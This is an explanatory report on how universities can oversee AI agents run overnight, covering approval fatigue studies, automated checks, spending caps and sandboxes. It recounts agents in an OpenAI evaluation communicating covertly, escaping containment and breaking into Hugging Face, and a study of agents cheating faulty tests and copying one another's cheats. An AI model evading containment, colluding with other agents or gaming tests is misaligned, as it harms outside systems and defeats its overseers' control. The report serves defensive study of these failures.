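Network rules cover some of the machines that a computing centre doesn't control. Under the University at Buffalo's *UB Network Connection Policy* (2011), whoever connects a device is responsible for all network activity from it. The policy includes a laptop at home connected to the campus network through a VPN, an encrypted link over the internet.

Buffalo's policy, last updated in 2012, counts a device as compromised if someone is using it to threaten or harm other devices. Unlike Kentucky's 2018 regulation, it would therefore clearly cover a machine whose agent attacked a company's server, even if no one had hijacked the agent.

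Staff can suspend the connection of a server on an ordinary wired office port. For a laptop on wireless or a VPN, they suspend the owner's university account. Both are last resorts for when time is short or the owner is unavailable or uncooperative, so staff would probably be allowed to use them at 02:00 while the student was asleep. Staff immediately disconnect only a campus computer that attacks Buffalo's own systems.

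The table gives the likely position at a university with rules like those described so far.

| Where the agent runs | Main rules | What the university can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cluster | The computing centre's conditions of use | Jobs, processes, files and network traffic | The jobs, the agent and the account |
| Laboratory server | Network and security policies | Network traffic, and the software if IT staff manage the server | The server's network connection |
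| Personal laptop | Network policy while connected; cluster rules if it submits jobs there | Traffic while connected | The connection or the university account |
| Commercial cloud | Purchasing, data and security policies | Bills and logs, if the university manages the account | The rented machines, if the university manages the account |
| Collaborator's system | The host's rules and any data agreement | Usually nothing directly | Its own accounts, data and keys |

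Disconnecting a laboratory server from the network soon stalls an agent that uses a commercial model, because the agent can no longer reach the provider. If the model runs on the server itself, the agent carries on and can still delete the laboratory's files, so somebody would have to enter the room and switch the machine off.

Buffalo's policy excludes private groups of research machines connected only to one another. This is sensible for a network policy, since such machines can't attack anyone outside the group. But it means nobody checks under this policy that the machines are isolated, and a student ends the isolation by plugging one of them into the campus network to download a package.

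### Levers that work off campus

The model key may be the most useful way to control agent runs off campus. If the university issued the key, revoking it stops the agent at its next step wherever it runs, although any job already in progress continues. A spending cap on the key also applies everywhere. Harvard's ban on personal keys therefore gives staff some control over runs they can't see, but not if a student breaks the ban or uses a local model.

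Purchasing rules take effect earlier. If the university pays only for cloud accounts it manages, laboratories have good reason to use accounts that staff can shut down. This does little to stop a student who pays for an account personally. Suspending the student's university account would cut the agent off from campus storage, but the agent would keep working if it had its own copy of the data.

When a university shares a dataset with a collaborator at another institution, the data agreement could require the collaborator to run agents in a sandbox, keep a log and name a person who can stop the run. The university might learn of a breach only if the collaborator reported it, so the agreement should also require prompt reporting. For public training text, there may be no agreement to add these terms to.

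Employment rules mostly work after someone has broken them. Buffalo disciplines people who violate its network policy, subject to collective bargaining agreements and the law. California's IS-3 policy covers student researchers, so it could apply to laboratory work on a private laptop. A student's personal project that uses public data, a home connection and the student's own money would probably fall outside nearly all these rules, though the agent could still attack the same company's server.

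### 450 requests in one night

Suppose the agent asks permission for ten commands in each 20-minute cycle, and the student spends 15 seconds on each request. Both figures are illustrative. Over 45 cycles, the agent makes 450 requests, which take 1 hour 52 minutes to review.

That is manageable in an afternoon, but the requests arrive every two minutes on average from 18:00 to 09:00. The agent also waits during each review, which stretches a cycle to 22.5 minutes and reduces the night to 40 cycles. If the student sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00, the agent waits for eight hours, or 24 cycles at the original pace. Four such agents in parallel would make 1,800 requests, one every 30 seconds, which would take seven and a half hours to review.

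Fifteen seconds may also be too short for a proper review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that an approver has to judge each action as an expert would, anticipate its side effects, and remember the agent's plan and earlier actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats this attention as a limited resource. It compares a system that asks its reviewer five questions a day with one that asks 500, and argues that by about the 300th routine approval the second reviewer is tired and primed to keep clicking. The student would receive the 300th request at about 04:00.

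### How often people miss harmful actions

Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The student's agent would make its 50th request by 19:40, so the other 400 would come at the stage when testers refused dangerous commands least often.

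The testers had less to lose than a student whose own files are at risk, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. But its usage data also suggest that many people don't read prompts closely. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem more willing to object when they have one larger decision to consider.

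*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder on an Anthropic study, reports that new users turn on fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt their agents more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent during the day, but it doesn't work overnight, when users are asleep.

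Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or 40%. Some were fairly benign, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 12 of the 34 participants let the assistant read private messages.

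Programmers also miss faults in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a defect. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, but there were few people in either group.

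A student who wakes up to find a higher score is in much the same position as these participants, because the visible check has passed. Time spent was a better sign of a good review than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Active supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites designed to manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, mostly because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and they often missed actions that happened quickly.

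Even a careful reader can't always tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative approval prompts in 31. For example, a prompt might show an ordinary build command but not that a malicious package will read the user's login key during the build. The harm was irreversible in 40% of the reports that gave enough information to judge. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these figures are better evidence of how agents cause harm than of how often they do.

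### Letting software approve commands

In Anthropic's study, an automated check using a second AI model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding one of them to the check would have raised the total to 943.

The check isn't reliable enough to work alone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

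The check fails safely when nobody is present. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program ends if it has no user interface. An interactive session instead stops and asks the user.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many Claude Code plans. The default settings on those plans now conflict with university rules, such as Arizona's, that require a person to approve each consequential command. Administrators can set a different default on the installations they manage, but a student with a personal copy may break the rule without changing any settings.

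Users can also write standing rules in advance. Yan asked 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When they were then asked about overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action.

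The result should be read with some caution because Yan added participants to the standing-rule group after the initial random assignment. Still, it suggests that a computing centre shouldn't ask students to fill in a blank list of permissions. Preset limits that block access to group storage don't depend on the student choosing "never".

### When OpenAI's containment failed

The intrusion into Hugging Face shows that a well-funded laboratory can have isolation, monitoring and security staff and still lose control of an experiment. Some of the failures concerned people and procedures that a university would also depend on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report give the following sequence:

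- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using an internal service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed that service. OpenAI took it offline, removed some of the agents' access and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
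- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert prompted the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion a day later.

The staff who responded on 27 June had the relevant evidence but let the run continue. The evaluations then restarted before the leaders of the response understood why the agents' messages mattered. Michigan's three-party check before laboratory work resumes is meant to prevent that kind of restart.

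OpenAI had software to monitor its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had identified the source.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A university could also have the software pause the run if nobody responds within that time. If an alert went out at 02:00 and nobody responded, the student's run would stop at 02:30 and lose about 20 cycles. That would be annoying after a false alarm, but the student could rerun those cycles the next night.

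The task also encouraged the agents to go too far. Of the evaluation's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task seems impossible. The student could similarly let the agent stop by accepting "no further improvement found" as a valid result and ending the run.

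OpenAI was also running the models without many of its usual safeguards. In a later test based on the same evaluation, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. So instructions can make misconduct much rarer, but they can't guarantee to prevent it.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the intrusion. It tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It ran an open model on its own machines instead, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A university with its own GPUs could set up an open model in advance for the same purpose.

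The evidence from universities is more limited, and the Harvard study reports no attack on an outside system. A lack of reports from other universities wouldn't be much reassurance, because a campus that keeps no record of its agents' traffic might never connect them with an attack. OpenAI took a week after the intrusion ended to connect its own agents with it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

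In OpenAI's evaluation, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how misconduct passes between agents under controlled conditions, in 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents based on six commercial models.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents from getting around the tests and allowed them to give up and explain why. Agents that made the faulty test pass were cheating. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

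When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record shows agents a method that works as well as what the team tolerates, and labelling a cheat "rejected" leaves the method visible.

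Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start it. Three rounds after the first agents copied the cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

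Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of fault. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. A university rule that trusts one company's agents and not another's would be risky.

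The results matter even for a loop with one agent. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it. The student's loop also keeps whatever raises the score. If the agent finds a way to train on the test data at 21:00, the score improves, the loop keeps the change, and the remaining 36 cycles build on a worthless result. To prevent this, the service outside the sandbox could calculate the score from data the agent never sees.

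For runs with subagents, a computing centre could require that:

- work enters the shared record as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends;
- rejected work goes where staff can read it but other agents can't, a measure that Vaid proposes testing;
- each subagent starts a new task with short notes, not the whole earlier conversation;
- an agent's report of a fault pauses acceptance until someone has checked it;
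- approval from another agent never counts as human approval.

The third rule comes from comparing two experiments. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Anthropic's software checks work when an agent hands it to a subagent and again when the results come back. The first check is necessary because the subagent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never requested can look authorised. A university shouldn't assume that every harness makes these checks. It would be safer to apply the time, network and file limits to the whole group of agents, so that starting a subagent never gives any of them more access.

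### Controls that work while everyone sleeps

A control can fail overnight because nobody responds to it or because the agent finds a way around it. Approval prompts can fail in both ways. Limits enforced outside the agent work while everyone is asleep, but somebody has to set them up, which is easier on the cluster than on a laptop.

| Control | What happens when nobody is watching | Where a university can use it |
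|---|---|---|
| Approval of each command | The agent waits, unless the user has switched prompts off | Any machine, if it controls the agent's settings |
| Automated check | Still works, but misses some dangerous actions | Agents that include one |
| Alert to staff | Fails unless somebody answers or the run pauses by itself | Systems it monitors |
| Time limit on jobs | Still works | The cluster; elsewhere somebody must add one |
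| Spending cap | Still works, with a small possible overrun | Anywhere, if it issued the key |
| Firewall | Still works unless the agent exploits a permitted service | Networks and cloud accounts it manages |
| Separate copy of files | Still protects the originals | Any machine, if the agent can't reach the originals |

Zhong and colleagues built a more flexible version of the last control. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent what each command has changed. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. YoloFS can't undo the leak of a key, however, and a cluster's administrators would have to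 install it because it is part of the operating system.

With limits like these, the student would need to decide carefully only twice, when agreeing the limits at 18:00 and when reviewing the results after 09:00. Participants who caught hidden defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues took 10.8 minutes per task, including time spent working with the agent. At that rate, reviewing all 45 variants would take about eight hours. If the loop had kept only five changes, the student could review them in 54 minutes, about half the time needed for 450 hurried approvals.
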